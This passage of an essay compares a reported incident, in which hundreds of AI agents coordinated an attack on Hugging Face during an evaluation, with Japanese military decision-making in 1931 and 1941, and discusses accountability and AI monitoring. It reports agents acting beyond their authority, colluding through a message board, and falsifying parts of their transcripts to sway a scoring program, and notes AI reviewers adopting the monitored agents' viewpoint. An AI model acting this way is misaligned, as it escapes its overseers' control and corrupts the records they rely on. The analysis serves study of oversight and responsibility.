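The navy probably refused to admit that it could not win partly to protect careers, its budget and its honour. The agents had no such interests to protect. Recruiters on the message board even persuaded agents that were running out of computing budget to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but inform the others. The agents were more like the officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 than the ministers of 1941, because they pursued a clear aim without authority while their superiors noticed only part of what they were doing. However, the cabinet of 1931 accepted and funded the conquest, while OpenAI stopped the tests and withdrew the model once it understood what had happened.

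OpenAI could also shut down any of the agents without their consent, a kind of power no Japanese premier had. Maruyama's theory depends on offices that can block one another, and this case had none. OpenAI failed to notice and interpret what its agents were doing, which is a different fault from being unable to overrule them.

Under the formal test, OpenAI was responsible for the attack because it could have prevented the attack by ending the evaluation. None of the 700 agents could have prevented it alone, since the others could have carried on, so if only the agents counted, no one would be responsible. The test is too crude to capture much of the case against the company, because the result would be the same if no alarm had sounded, and ignoring a warning is surely worse than never receiving one.

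The records of the AI agents are far better than those from 1941. Historians have conflicting accounts of the meeting at Konoe's house, each from someone with a side to defend, whereas METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, and agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent, apparently as small tests. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to rely on AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

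The falsified records also suggest that agents may not be more candid than the defendants in Tokyo, even though they have no fear of punishment. The agents tried to alter the transcripts because they expected a scoring program to read them. A defendant facing execution has a much stronger motive, but a record can become untrustworthy whenever its author benefits from how it looks.

A developer can retrain a model or take it out of use, as OpenAI did when it deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. That may prevent another attack, but it does not hold the model accountable, so an agent cannot be responsible for a decision in the way a minister can. However much authority people give an agent, accountability has to rest with the people or companies that built it, deployed it or set its task.

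AI agents may also be worse than rival ministries at catching one another's errors. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on the same few models and share their flaws. If three reviewers each wrongly approve one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one in a thousand. If they are copies that fail on the same requests, all three will approve one in ten. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single model, and more than 90 percent of those already active on the board joined in. The Japanese army and navy did disagree, and in summer 1941 the navy's opposition helped keep the army from attacking the Soviet Union.
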